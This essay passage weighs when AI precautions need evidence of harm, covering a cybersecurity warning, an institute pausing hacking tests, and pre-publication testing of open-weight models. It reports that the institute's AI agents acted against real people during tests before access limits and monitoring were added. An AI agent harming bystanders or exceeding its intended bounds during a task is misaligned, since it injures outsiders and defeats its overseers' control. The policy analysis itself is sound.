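Both standards can go wrong. Almost every powerful technology has a plausible route to disaster, so a government that acted on every plausible mechanism would restrict many useful technologies. Waiting for harm is dangerous when the risk is rising. If the monthly risk doubled every three months and a government took a year after the first disaster to bring in new rules, the risk would by then be sixteen times as high as when the disaster happened.

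How much evidence a precaution needs depends on how burdensome it is. The NCSC responded to Zero Energy by warning that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations" and urging them to act without waiting for a disaster. A plausible mechanism is enough to justify that advice, because installing updates and adding a second login check would protect the wholesaler from ordinary thieves even if AI changes attacks only incrementally.

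The AI Security Institute's own experience is an example of the other standard. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests only after its agents had acted against real people. It then tightened the agents' internet access, arranged to monitor the tests as they run and reconsidered the tests' design. By 1 October it could resume most of them. The institute could pause, fix the problem and continue because it controlled the tests.

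Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them. But a rule against publishing the most capable models would deprive small companies and independent researchers of tools they could use for defence, and it would do little good if an equally capable model were already available elsewhere. A plausible story about misuse is weak support for such a rule, but evidence of a catastrophe would arrive too late to keep the model involved from attackers.

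Testing the particular model before publication would provide better evidence than either. Developers could run it on a network like Zero Energy, with a security team defending, and compare it with the open-weight models that attackers already have. If it did no better than those models, publishing it would add little danger. If it could beat the defenders when the others couldn't, developers would have a strong case for holding it back, even if no one had yet been harmed.
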